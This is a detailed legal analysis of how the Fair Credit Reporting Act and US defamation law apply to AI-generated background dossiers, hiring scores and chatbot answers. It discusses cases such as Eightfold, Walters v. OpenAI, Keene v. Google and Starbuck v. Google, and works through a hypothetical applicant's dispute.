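The U.S. Code defines a consumer report as a consumer reporting agency's communication of information bearing on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must be used, expected to be used or collected at least partly to help decide whether the person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, a job, or another purpose the Act permits. Job decisions include promotion, reassignment and retention.

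A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for money or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people in order to furnish consumer reports to third parties. It must also use a means of interstate commerce, as any online service does. The definitions of "consumer reporting agency" and "consumer report" are circular, because a seller becomes an agency by aiming to furnish consumer reports and a text becomes a consumer report by coming from an agency. In practice, courts look at how the seller intended customers to use the product.

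| Condition | Chatbot answer | People-search page | AI research report an employer buys | Hiring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears on character, reputation or personal characteristics | Usually | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Serves a decision on a job, credit or insurance | Only if the user has one to make | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Seller assembles or evaluates information on people | Arguable with web search, doubtful without | Yes | Yes | Disputed if the employer supplies the data |
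| Seller means to furnish consumer reports to third parties | Hard to show | Depends on its marketing and customers | Yes | Disputed |
| Does the Act apply? | Probably not | Depends | Almost certainly | Unsettled |

The condition about content excludes little, since "mode of living" and "general reputation" cover nearly anything one might write about a person. Most cases depend on purpose, so a curious neighbour's question to a chatbot falls outside the Act. A chatbot's answer to a recruiter may keep Dana Weber from getting a job, but the provider sells text on every subject and can plausibly deny that it intends to furnish reports on applicants.

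A recruiter whose own AI agent compiles the profile is probably outside the Act too, because an employer that keeps its research to itself doesn't supply it to third parties. A hospital that orders a profile from a screening company must give the applicant a copy before rejecting her, but if it types her name into a chatbot instead, it probably owes her nothing under the Act.

The Act most clearly covers research reports that employers buy. A company that regularly sells background reports to employers is a consumer reporting agency, as it would have been in 1970, whether a detective or a language model writes the text.

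### Whether a "not for employment use" notice protects the seller

Many people-search sites tell customers not to use their pages for hiring. Such a notice could take a site outside the Act because the seller's purpose matters so much to whether the Act applies, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps to enforce the Act, doesn't consider a notice enough on its own. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges. According to the FTC, Spokeo had marketed its profiles to recruiters and then changed its terms to say it wasn't a consumer reporting agency, without making sure that existing customers stopped using the profiles for hiring.

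A year later the FTC settled with Filiquarian, which sold phone apps for searching criminal records. The company's disclaimer contradicted its advertising, which suggested using the apps to check job applicants. Kistler and Bhaumik cite a blog post from that January, in the title of which the FTC warned companies that just saying they aren't a consumer reporting agency isn't enough.

A seller that bans the use of its reports for hiring is more likely to fall outside the Act if it enforces the ban. Thomson Reuters sells a database of personal records called CLEAR, mainly to investigators. A Georgia health agency used it to check a job applicant named Kidd and rejected the application after the report wrongly showed a theft conviction. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that Thomson Reuters wasn't a consumer reporting agency, because a company must specifically intend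 to furnish consumer reports to be one. Thomson Reuters had banned hiring checks in its contracts and taken steps to enforce the ban. Kidd therefore had no claim against it under the Act.

Chatbot providers have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for ChatGPT forbade users to use its answers about a person to make employment or credit decisions about them. The provider of a general chatbot with such a clause would probably win under the Second Circuit's test. Whitebridge would be in a weaker position if an American court applied the Act to it, assuming noyb is right that it promotes its reports for hiring.

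### What employers and sellers must do before a rejection

Before an employer obtains a report on a job applicant, section 1681b of the U.S. Code, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, requires it to tell the applicant in writing that it may do so, in a document that contains nothing else. The applicant must authorise this in writing. The agency that compiles the report may not furnish it until the employer certifies that it has met these requirements, will follow the rules on rejecting applicants, and won't use the report to break equal employment laws. The agency must also supply a summary of the applicant's rights. Looser rules apply to many transport jobs.

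Section 1681e(b) requires the agency to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when it prepares a report. To prove a violation, the person has to show that the report was inaccurate and that reasonable procedures would have prevented the error. Courts weigh the harm an error can do against the burden of preventing it, which counts against an AI dossier service because its checks can take little effort. It can compare a second identifier before linking an article to a person, and drop any accusation that it can't trace to a source. A service that does neither and reports a fabricated conviction will have difficulty showing that its procedures were reasonable.

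Section 1681k adds a stricter rule for public records, such as convictions, that could hurt someone's chances of getting a job. The agency must either tell the person that it is reporting the record and who will receive it, or maintain "strict procedures" to keep such records complete and up to date. If the agency chose to notify people, they would learn of a false conviction at the same time as the employer.

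Before rejecting an applicant even partly because of the report, the employer must give the applicant a copy and a description of their rights. The Act doesn't say how long the employer must then wait, though employers commonly allow about five business days. After the rejection, the employer must give the applicant another notice under section 1681m, which names the agency and tells the applicant that they have 60 days to request a free copy of their file and can dispute what it says.

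Rankings fit awkwardly into this sequence. If a recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 900, nobody ever decides to reject the other 850. But an adverse action includes any employment decision that "adversely affects" a prospective employee, so a court could treat the cut-off as the rejection. The employer would then have to send each of the 850 a copy of their report before applying the cut-off. Emailing the copies would cost little, but few employers would want to answer the replies.

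### Seeing the file and disputing it

Under section 1681g, people can ask an agency for everything in their file, the sources, and the names of everyone who received a report. For employment reports, the list of recipients goes back two years. People can ask without having been rejected for anything, so the right also covers someone who only suspects that a company sells profiles of them.

Under the Act, a file contains only information that the agency has "recorded and retained", so a service that writes each profile from scratch and then deletes it could argue that it has no file, even though the same search would produce the same error tomorrow. The definition applies however the information is stored, so someone could argue that a model's weights are a file, but no court seems to have considered that argument. The Act also lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" from a file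 disclosure. A company selling hiring scores could try to use that exception, and the applicant would then depend on the employer's duty to hand over the report.

Under section 1681i, the agency must reinvestigate a disputed entry free of charge within 30 days of receiving the dispute, with up to 15 more days if the person sends further relevant information during that time. It must notify whoever supplied the entry within five business days of receiving the dispute, consider what the person sends, and report the result in writing within five business days of finishing. It can end the reinvestigation early only if it reasonably considers the dispute frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the person gave too little information to investigate.

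The agency must correct or delete an entry that is wrong, incomplete or cannot be verified. The rule on unverifiable entries is the most useful one for wrongly attributed views and affiliations, because the person doesn't have to prove that they never held an opinion. The agency must have procedures to keep deleted entries from reappearing. On request, it must also notify employers who received the report in the past two years that an entry was deleted. If the entry stays, the person can add a short statement, which later reports have to include or summarise.

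The quality of the reinvestigation is often in dispute. In 1997 the Third Circuit appeals court held that an agency may have to do more than repeat what its original source said. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report showed a growing debt even after the card issuer had credited back the fees and interest. A federal court in Illinois let her claim against three credit bureaus go ahead. For an AI dossier, a proper reinvestigation would compare the disputed statement with its source, as the Munich judges proposed for AI Overviews, instead of asking the model again.

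### Damages

An agency or employer that negligently violates the Act owes the person their actual losses and legal costs under section 1681o. For a wilful violation, section 1681n lets the person claim either their actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal costs. Kistler and Bhaumik read that range as applying to each violation, but the section ties it to each consumer, so a service that breaks three rules for one applicant might owe one sum or three. People must sue within two years of discovering a violation and within five years of when it happened. Most courts have refused to let private plaintiffs obtain an injunction under the Act, so people usually have to get errors corrected through the dispute procedure.

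In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company that violates the Act recklessly does so wilfully, even if it doesn't know it is breaking the law. But a company isn't reckless if it followed an objectively reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if that reading turns out to be wrong. This protects companies with new kinds of product, because the first to be sued can usually point to the lack of earlier rulings. So even if a court decides that an AI company is a consumer reporting agency, the company could still avoid the minimum damages the Act sets for wilful violations.

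A single software mistake can give rise to a large class action. According to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*, Equifax has agreed to pay $100 million over inaccurate scores it reported to lenders because of a three-week coding error in 2022.

### Who can sue

Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a real injury. Two Supreme Court rulings on this requirement arose from errors very similar to those in AI dossiers.

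Thomas Robins found a Spokeo page that described him as a wealthy, married father in his fifties with a job and a graduate degree. He said all of this was false and that he was looking for work, and he sued under the Act on behalf of a class. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that a violation of the Act doesn't automatically cause the injury needed to sue in federal court. The injury must be "concrete" as well as personal, and the Court doubted that a wrong zip code alone could cause concrete harm. It sent the case back because the lower court hadn't considered whether Robins's injury was concrete.

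The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in 2017 that Robins could sue Spokeo over errors in his profile. The errors concerned his age, education, marital status and employment, which all matter to employers. Robins had argued that although the errors were flattering, they made him look overqualified and less willing to move. The court's reasoning helps people whose AI profiles are wrong but not insulting, such as a junior accountant described as a finance director. The Supreme Court never decided whether Spokeo was a consumer reporting agency.

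In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check and refused to sell to him because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, sold an alert that compared customers with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. The software compared only first and last names, not middle names or birth dates, and two people on the list were also called Sergio Ramirez.

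TransUnion had reason to know better, because in 2010 the Third Circuit had upheld a verdict against it in favor of Sandra Cortez. The same product had linked her to a Colombian trafficker who had a similar name but was born 27 years after her.

Ramirez sued for a class of 8,185 people whose files contained such an alert. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in total, which the Ninth Circuit cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that only 1,853 of them could sue over TransUnion's procedures. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on these people to businesses during the period at issue, and the majority compared the harm to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion hadn't sent it to anyone in that period. The majority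 compared the unsent alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer, and found no concrete harm. At the reduced rate per person, the 1,853 would receive about $9 million in total.

The Court also rejected TransUnion's argument that the alert was harmless because it reported only a potential match, reasoning that being called a potential terrorist is close enough to being called a terrorist. A dossier service that says someone "may have links to" an extremist group should expect courts to reject the same argument.

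Many people described in false AI dossiers can dispute them but probably can't get damages in federal court, because the service has stored the profile without selling it to anyone. They may still be able to sue in state courts, which don't have to follow the federal rule requiring a concrete injury. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that one California appeals court has decided that people suing under the Act there don't need a concrete injury, but the state's appeals courts now disagree on this.

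### The Bureau's circular and its withdrawal

In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for the Act, tried to settle how the Act applies to newer kinds of report. The CFPB's *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024) told enforcement agencies to consider whether the employer uses the report to judge a worker and whether the company behind the report assembled or evaluated information to produce it.

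The CFPB went further than earlier guidance on the second point, saying a company could qualify by collecting people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. Its example was a phone app that rates drivers for employers using data from other employers or public sources. A 1997 FTC staff opinion had treated a seller of software for merging credit reports as outside the Act because the customer did the assembling. The CFPB said software companies now run and update their products continuously, so the old opinion no longer fits many of them.

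The Act excludes from consumer reports any report "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report. This lets a former employer describe its own dealings with a worker. The National Law Review suggests that courts may have to consider whether the exclusion applies to hiring scores. The Bureau also read this exclusion narrowly, saying it doesn't cover a report that includes an algorithmic score. The Bureau has the better argument, because a prediction built from other people's careers is hard to describe as "solely" about one person's dealings with the report's maker.

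The circular was a statement of policy and bound no company or court. In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew it along with dozens of other guidance documents, arguing that it should issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduces compliance burdens. It also abandoned a proposed rule that would have brought more data brokers under the Act. The statute itself did not change, and private plaintiffs, the FTC and the states can still enforce it. But judges no longer have a current interpretation from the main regulator to consider, and companies can more easily argue that their own reading is reasonable under *Safeco*.

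### Kistler v. Eightfold

Eightfold's customers include Microsoft, PayPal and Morgan Stanley. According to Kistler and Bhaumik, its software gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and lower-ranked applications often go unread. The score reflects the applicant's skills, past and predicted future job titles, and likelihood of joining a company like the one hiring. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert".

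Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for several jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, received an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after applying. On 20 January 2026 they sued Eightfold in a California state court on behalf of applicants throughout the US. They allege that the company combined their applications with material from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, scored them, and supplied the results to employers without obtaining the certifications the Act requires or providing summaries of applicants' rights.

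The plaintiffs don't identify a false statement about themselves, since they say nobody showed them the reports. Their federal claim is therefore about missing certificates and notices, and doesn't use the accuracy rule in section 1681e(b). This avoids an argument over whether a score of 2.5 out of 5 describes somebody inaccurately, but Eightfold could still dispute concrete injury by saying that a missing certificate harmed nobody. The plaintiffs already argue that they lost the chance to correct their reports before employers acted on them.

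Eightfold denies the allegations. The National Law Review quotes its statement that the platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". By April 2026 the case was in federal court in San Francisco, and Eightfold had asked the judge to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that employers build the software into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act doesn't apply to software that analyses what applicants provide.

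That defence depends heavily on where the data come from. If Eightfold analyses only a résumé and a job description, it resembles a spreadsheet that also rates applicants. If it adds web data, or learns from one employer's applicants to rate another's, it resembles the driving app in the Bureau's example. The plaintiffs quote Eightfold's privacy policy and marketing, which mention outside sources and more than 1.5 billion data points. Their argument about training data is weaker, because a model can learn from other people's careers without adding any facts about Kistler.

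Eightfold's best precedent is *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision that binds the San Francisco court. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans, licensed software that told lenders whether a loan qualified. The court held that the lenders, not Fannie Mae, assembled the information, using the software as a tool, and that Fannie Mae's aim was to buy loans, not to furnish reports. Eightfold can rely on the first point, but the second is harder for it to use because its business is assessing applicants for other companies.

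Jon Polenberg, a Florida trial lawyer, defends the software companies in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. These are sensible tests. He also argues that AI models aren't reporting agencies because they produce output only when somebody activates them, but that reasoning would exempt conventional background checkers too, since they wait for an order before looking anyone up.

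In *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, Mills (2026) still described the question as open on 1 October 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion to dismiss since then. If the federal judge finds no concrete injury, the case would normally return to state court, where the split among California's appeals courts would matter.

A second claim, under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, could cost Eightfold more if applicants sue individually, because the law provides for damages of at least $10,000 per person. That minimum doesn't apply in class actions.

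### The limit on defamation claims

The Act limits lawsuits against agencies and employers in return for its disclosure duties. Under section 1681h(e), a person generally can't sue an agency, a user of a report or a supplier of information for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information the person learned through the Act's disclosure procedures, unless the information was false and furnished "with malice or willful intent to injure". The person can still sue under the Act itself.

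Under this wording, it matters how someone learned of the error. If Dana Weber first reads the fraud allegation in the copy that the hospital must give her, she probably has to prove malice to win a defamation suit against the service, although a private person can normally sue over carelessness. If a friend shows her the profile, she can argue that this limit doesn't apply, and keeping the friend's copy, with the date, could help her do so. Courts have read the section in different ways, so she shouldn't count on that argument succeeding.

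Malice is easier to prove after a dispute. A service that receives evidence that the convicted Dana Weber doesn't exist, and then sells the same statement to another employer, would have difficulty claiming an honest mistake. The Act's malice requirement doesn't apply where the Act itself doesn't, which is probably the case for an ordinary chatbot answer.

### Dana Weber's dispute

Suppose Weber lives in Ohio and an American service sold her profile to the hospital. On 1 March her friend tells her about the profile. She first looks through her application papers for a separate disclosure form with her signature. If there isn't one, the hospital had no right to order the profile.

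She then writes to the recruiter. The Act requires the hospital to send her a copy of the profile before it rejects her, but not whenever she asks, so she points out that duty and asks for time to dispute the profile. On the same day she asks the service for her file and disputes the four statements. She sends the same evidence as she would in Germany, but with her FBI record or a letter from the court instead of the certificate showing a clean record.

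| False statement | What the service must verify | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| She belongs to an extremist group | That the article is about her | Deletion |
| She wants the hostel closed | That the words are hers | Deletion or correction |
| She is on the far right | The basis for the label | Deletion, unless the service defends it as an opinion |
| A court convicted her of fraud in 2019 | A court record | Deletion |

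Weber's dispute over the political label is less certain to succeed, because the Act, unlike the GDPR, doesn't ban guesses about politics. Some federal courts have also held that an entry is inaccurate only if someone can objectively and readily verify the error, which is hard to do for "far right". Weber should therefore rely on the service's duty to delete information it can't verify, and point out that two of the label's supposed grounds are false.

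If the service receives her dispute on 1 March, it has until about the end of the month to finish checking it, or mid-April if she sends more evidence during the check. When it deletes the entries, she asks it to notify the hospital. The hospital can still appoint someone else before the dispute is resolved, because the Act entitles her to see the report before it rejects her but doesn't require it to wait for the outcome.

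If the recruiter rejects her without sending the report, she can sue the hospital for failing to send it and the service for its careless matching. She has standing to bring the accuracy claim because the profile reached an employer, like the 1,853 people in *Ramirez* whose reports went to third parties and unlike the 6,332 whose reports did not. To recover lost wages, she has to show that she lost the job because of the profile, and the best evidence of that is in the recruiter's emails. She can recover statutory damages without that proof, but only if the violation was wilful.

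A class action would put more pressure on the service. If it sold profiles of 20,000 applicants without obtaining the employers' certificates, and a court found this wilful, statutory damages at one award per person would total $2 million to $20 million, before punitive damages and legal costs. A federal court might count only applicants whom the violation concretely harmed. If a quarter of the profiles contained a damaging falsehood, that could leave 5,000 people and statutory damages of $500,000 to $5 million. Weber's own share would be at most $1,000, roughly a week's pay in the job she applied for, before any punitive damages.

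## Suing for defamation over a dossier

Defamation law applies to a dossier regardless of who wrote it or why. It can cover a chatbot's answer to a curious neighbour as well as a report sold to an employer, and it can compensate someone for a lost job. But the person described has to prove more than under the GDPR or the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and in the US the First Amendment's protection of speech further limits claims.

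State laws differ, but an American plaintiff generally has to prove that someone made a false and damaging statement of fact, that the statement was about the plaintiff, that it reached someone other than the plaintiff, that the publisher was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Courts developed these requirements for human authors, who know what they wrote and about whom. A company that runs a language model often doesn't know what the model has generated about a person until that person complains.

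The law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine defamation lawsuits over AI output in US courts by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). No US court had awarded damages over a chatbot's answer when the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. None appears to have done so since.

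### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed in a lawsuit. ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open the link and that the case was more recent than its training data. After more attempts, it produced a summary in which the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, and within about ninety minutes he knew the accusation was false.

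Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial after both sides have gathered evidence. The judge gave three reasons, each enough on its own to defeat the claim.

ChatGPT's answer didn't defame Walters, because Riehl couldn't reasonably have taken it as fact. The test under Georgia law is whether a statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had agreed to terms that mentioned incorrect output, and had just received two warnings about this document.

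Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program that it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, no matter how much care it took. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert described the company's "industry-leading" work to reduce errors, and Walters didn't try to rebut this.

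Finally, Walters testified that he had lost nothing, so there was no harm to compensate. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, thinks the suit was too weak to teach much. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a commentary on his blog, he points out that if ordinary disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, nobody has any reason to bring one. He also doubts that industry practice is a good standard, since OpenAI largely sets it. Nataly Tedone, a London lawyer writing for the media law blog Inforrm, accepts the result on its facts but expects it to be harder to repeat as people trust AI systems more.

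Riehl is a special case because he doubted the answer from the start and could check it. A recruiter who orders a profile of Dana Weber has no original document to compare it with, and probably wouldn't have ordered the profile if there were one. The judge's reasoning about fault applies much more widely than the reasoning about Riehl, because it doesn't depend on who read the answer.

### Disclaimers

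OpenAI's defence resembles the one that succeeded in the Supreme Court's 1988 case on a magazine's parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, which no reader could have taken for fact. A commentary published by the think tank AEI makes this comparison and observes that OpenAI was in effect asking people to treat its answers as fiction. But unlike readers of a parody, people who ask a chatbot who somebody is want a factual answer.

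According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters compared OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip" who says a story may not be true and then tells it. Volokh had made a similar argument in his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*. Defamation law has long held people responsible for repeating a rumour even if they label it as one, and he saw no reason to treat an AI company's general warning differently.

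*Keene v. Google* tests whether the argument holds for ordinary searchers. Jimmy Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then worked undercover in prison for the FBI to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, according to his lawsuit, people searching Google saw AI Overviews that described Keene as serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Hall is the one serving a life sentence. Most of the false answers came up in searches for Keene's net worth, and each false answer cited a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the claim.

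Google asked a federal court in Illinois to dismiss the case, arguing that AI Overviews carry a warning that they "may include mistakes" and that anyone could have clicked the link. On 14 September 2026 the judge let most of the case go ahead, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no warning, so whether one appeared was left to be resolved later in the case. The judge found that a link to a source makes a claim look better supported and gives readers less reason to check it. He distinguished *Walters* because someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts, "not AI work product".

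The two rulings suggest that a warning counts for more when it is specific. A reader who sees "I can't open this document" learns that the summary after it has no basis. "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it gives no reason to doubt any particular one. The general warning also becomes less persuasive as models improve, because a reader who has seen a hundred correct answers will reasonably believe the next. Companies that sell background reports have the least to gain from a disclaimer, since customers pay for the reports to rely on them. The Munich judges rejected a similar defence under German law.

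### Fact, opinion and half-truth

In most of these cases, nobody disputes that the statement is false. Cases are harder when a model exaggerates something true. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the businessman Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court ruled against him only on registration, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. He sued Google and X, alleging that their AI answers stated that a court had found he committed fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy compares his claims to the ordinary libel suits that newspapers face for overstating an accusation.

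American courts ignore small errors if the gist of a statement is true. One of the overviews Keene sued over said he "was convicted of drug trafficking", and the court granted Google's motion on that part of his case. His conviction had been expunged, so he might have had a good argument for removing the entry under the Fair Credit Reporting Act or the GDPR.

A statement must also be one that evidence could prove false. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that adding "in my opinion" doesn't protect a statement that implies false facts, so "I think he is a liar" can be defamatory if it suggests that the speaker knows of a lie. Political labels are usually too vague to prove false, so suits over them tend to fail. In *Buckley v. Littell* (1976), a federal appeals court held that calling the conservative writer William F. Buckley a "fellow traveler" of fascism was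 opinion, but that saying someone belongs to a party is a factual claim.

These rules assume that somebody holds the opinion, but nobody at a profiling service has looked at Dana Weber's life and concluded that she is on the far right. A court could still protect the label, because the test is how readers understand the words. But a reader who sees "far right" in a background report will probably assume that the service found evidence for it, and under *Milkovich* the plaintiff can argue that the label implies undisclosed facts. The argument is stronger if the profile gives no reasons, because readers then can't judge the label for themselves.

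### When a false view or affiliation is defamatory

Many false statements about people's views are not defamatory. To be defamatory, a statement has to make the community think less of the person or deter others from dealing with them. In most places, falsely saying that a Republican voted for a Democrat does neither.

Accusations of belonging to an extreme group are usually defamatory. In 1945 a federal appeals court let a lawyer sue *Reader's Digest* for describing him as a representative of the Communist Party in Massachusetts. It was enough that some respectable readers would think less of him. The leading American case on defamation of private individuals arose from something close to a dossier. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, falsely called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record.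 Gertz eventually won $400,000.

What counts as defamatory depends on the audience and changes with public attitudes. New York courts treated a false claim that someone was gay as obviously defamatory until 2012, when an appeals court ruled that view out of date. The law takes damage to someone in their profession especially seriously. A falsely attributed opinion that would not harm a shopkeeper can end a reporter's career if it suggests biased reporting.

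The same rule applies to invented quotations. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations in a profile of him. The Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words doesn't amount to knowingly publishing a falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. It is therefore hard to sue over a made-up quotation that expresses what the person really thinks, even in words they wouldn't have chosen.

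### False light

Some US states offer another claim, called false light, for falsehoods that are highly offensive without being defamatory. The Supreme Court considered it in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). Escaped convicts had held the Hill family hostage and treated them politely, but *Life* magazine presented a violent play as a re-enactment of their ordeal. The article portrayed the Hills as brave victims of violence, which didn't damage their reputation but gave the public a false picture of a painful event in their lives.

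A false light claim could suit someone to whom an AI system falsely attributes a religion, an illness or a political conversion. The plaintiff must show that the falsehood reached the public at large or a great many people, so a profile sold to one recruiter normally doesn't count, while an AI Overview might. Plaintiffs usually have to prove actual malice as well, though some states require less of private individuals. Several states, including Texas, Florida and Minnesota, don't recognise false light, mostly because their courts thought it overlapped too much with defamation.

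### Whether the statement is about the plaintiff

A newspaper normally means to write about the person it libels, but an AI system that confuses two people may attach a true statement about one to the other. The provider can then argue that the statement was never about the plaintiff. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whom readers would take the statement to be about.

Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace professor, with Jeffrey Battle, a terrorist whose first name differs only in the order of two letters. Its summary described the professor's career and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Because it included the professor's nickname and the word "however", the summary could only be read as describing one man. Correct personal details also identified the person in MacIsaac's and Keene's cases.

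It is harder to sue over a profile that contains only a name and a crime, because it may be unclear whom it describes. An English case from 1940 shows how such a suit might go. The *Daily Express* reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old man from Camberwell in London, had been convicted of bigamy. That was true of one Harold Newstead, but a barber of the same name and about the same age also lived in Camberwell. The court let the barber sue because reasonable readers could think the report meant him, but the jury awarded him only a farthing, the smallest coin at the time. In the US, he would also have had to show that the newspaper was careless in not distinguishing the two men.

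### Publication in Starbuck v. Google

Publication requires only one reader other than the plaintiff, but that reader can be hard to find. Unlike a newspaper article, which has a known circulation, a chatbot's answer may exist in a single account. Answers that the plaintiff or the plaintiff's lawyers obtained while testing the system don't help much, because publication depends on what others read.

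Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation, accusing it in *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) of giving users a false "biography" of him. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), says the case is about Google's older chatbot, Bard. However, the 22 answers Starbuck is suing over date from 14 August to 17 October 2025, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

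The answers accused Starbuck of raping a minor, stalking a former wife who doesn't exist, taking part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't claim that any of this is true. It argued that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone else who had received the answers.

Starbuck pointed to his children and colleagues and to two strangers who had approached him in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group was discussing whether to support his business causes, and the other believed he had been at the riot. He also relied on a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the system he accused of constantly lying about him.

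Adams accepted the number for now. At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible, and it was possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly. The judge called the number the "necessary link" between the 22 answers and anyone who might have read them, which is a lot to rest on a chatbot's reply about itself. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying the two strangers would probably be a problem. Google's logs should show who received the answers, and a plaintiff whose case survives dismissal can demand them.

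Under Delaware law, Starbuck doesn't have to prove that any reader believed the answers, only that a reader would understand them as damaging. But someone must have read them. In *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024), a federal appeals court threw out a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over a screening report that listed a tenant as a possible match with a government sanctions list. The landlord had received the report, but there was no evidence that anyone had looked at the entry. Someone suing over a long dossier should therefore try to establish which pages the recruiter read.

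### Fault

The Supreme Court ruled in Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc. (1974) that states may not hold a publisher liable for defaming a private person unless the publisher was at fault. In most states, that means the publisher was negligent. Public figures have to prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence. Courts also treat people who have become prominent in one controversy as public figures for statements about that controversy.

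Actual malice concerns what somebody believed, and a language model has no beliefs in the sense the courts meant, so the plaintiff has to look at what the company's staff believed. Delaware's courts require proof of the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication, but nobody at an AI company chose the words. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's briefing *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) calls fault the largest obstacle for plaintiffs.

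In his complaint, Starbuck made the unusual claim that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams declined to rule out that the system could inspect its own design and report on it accurately. Volokh thinks other parts of the complaint could succeed, but in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) he calls these admissions "red herrings" because a chatbot's statements aren't evidence of the facts. He is right, particularly if the user asked the chatbot to confess.

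The judge also noted that the system had allegedly made up its sources, which courts can treat as a sign of actual malice. That inference makes sense for a reporter, who knows when a source is made up, but a model's fake citation isn't evidence of what any Google employee knew.

### Notice as a way to prove fault

Starbuck's complaints to Google are much better evidence. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard had tied him to a white supremacist, and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again the following February, and two days later the employee wrote that she had been unable to help him and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 answers in the lawsuit came after the second letter.

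The letters aren't in the court file, so nobody outside the case knows which falsehoods they listed. The judge considered it enough that the letters might have listed the same ones and might have reached people who could have acted.

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh proposed basing liability mainly on notice. A company that learns its system is producing a specific false statement about someone should block the statement or be liable as a publisher that knew it was false. He would also hold the company liable to private people who can prove a loss if it negligently left out an obvious safeguard, such as checking that a quotation exists before including it.

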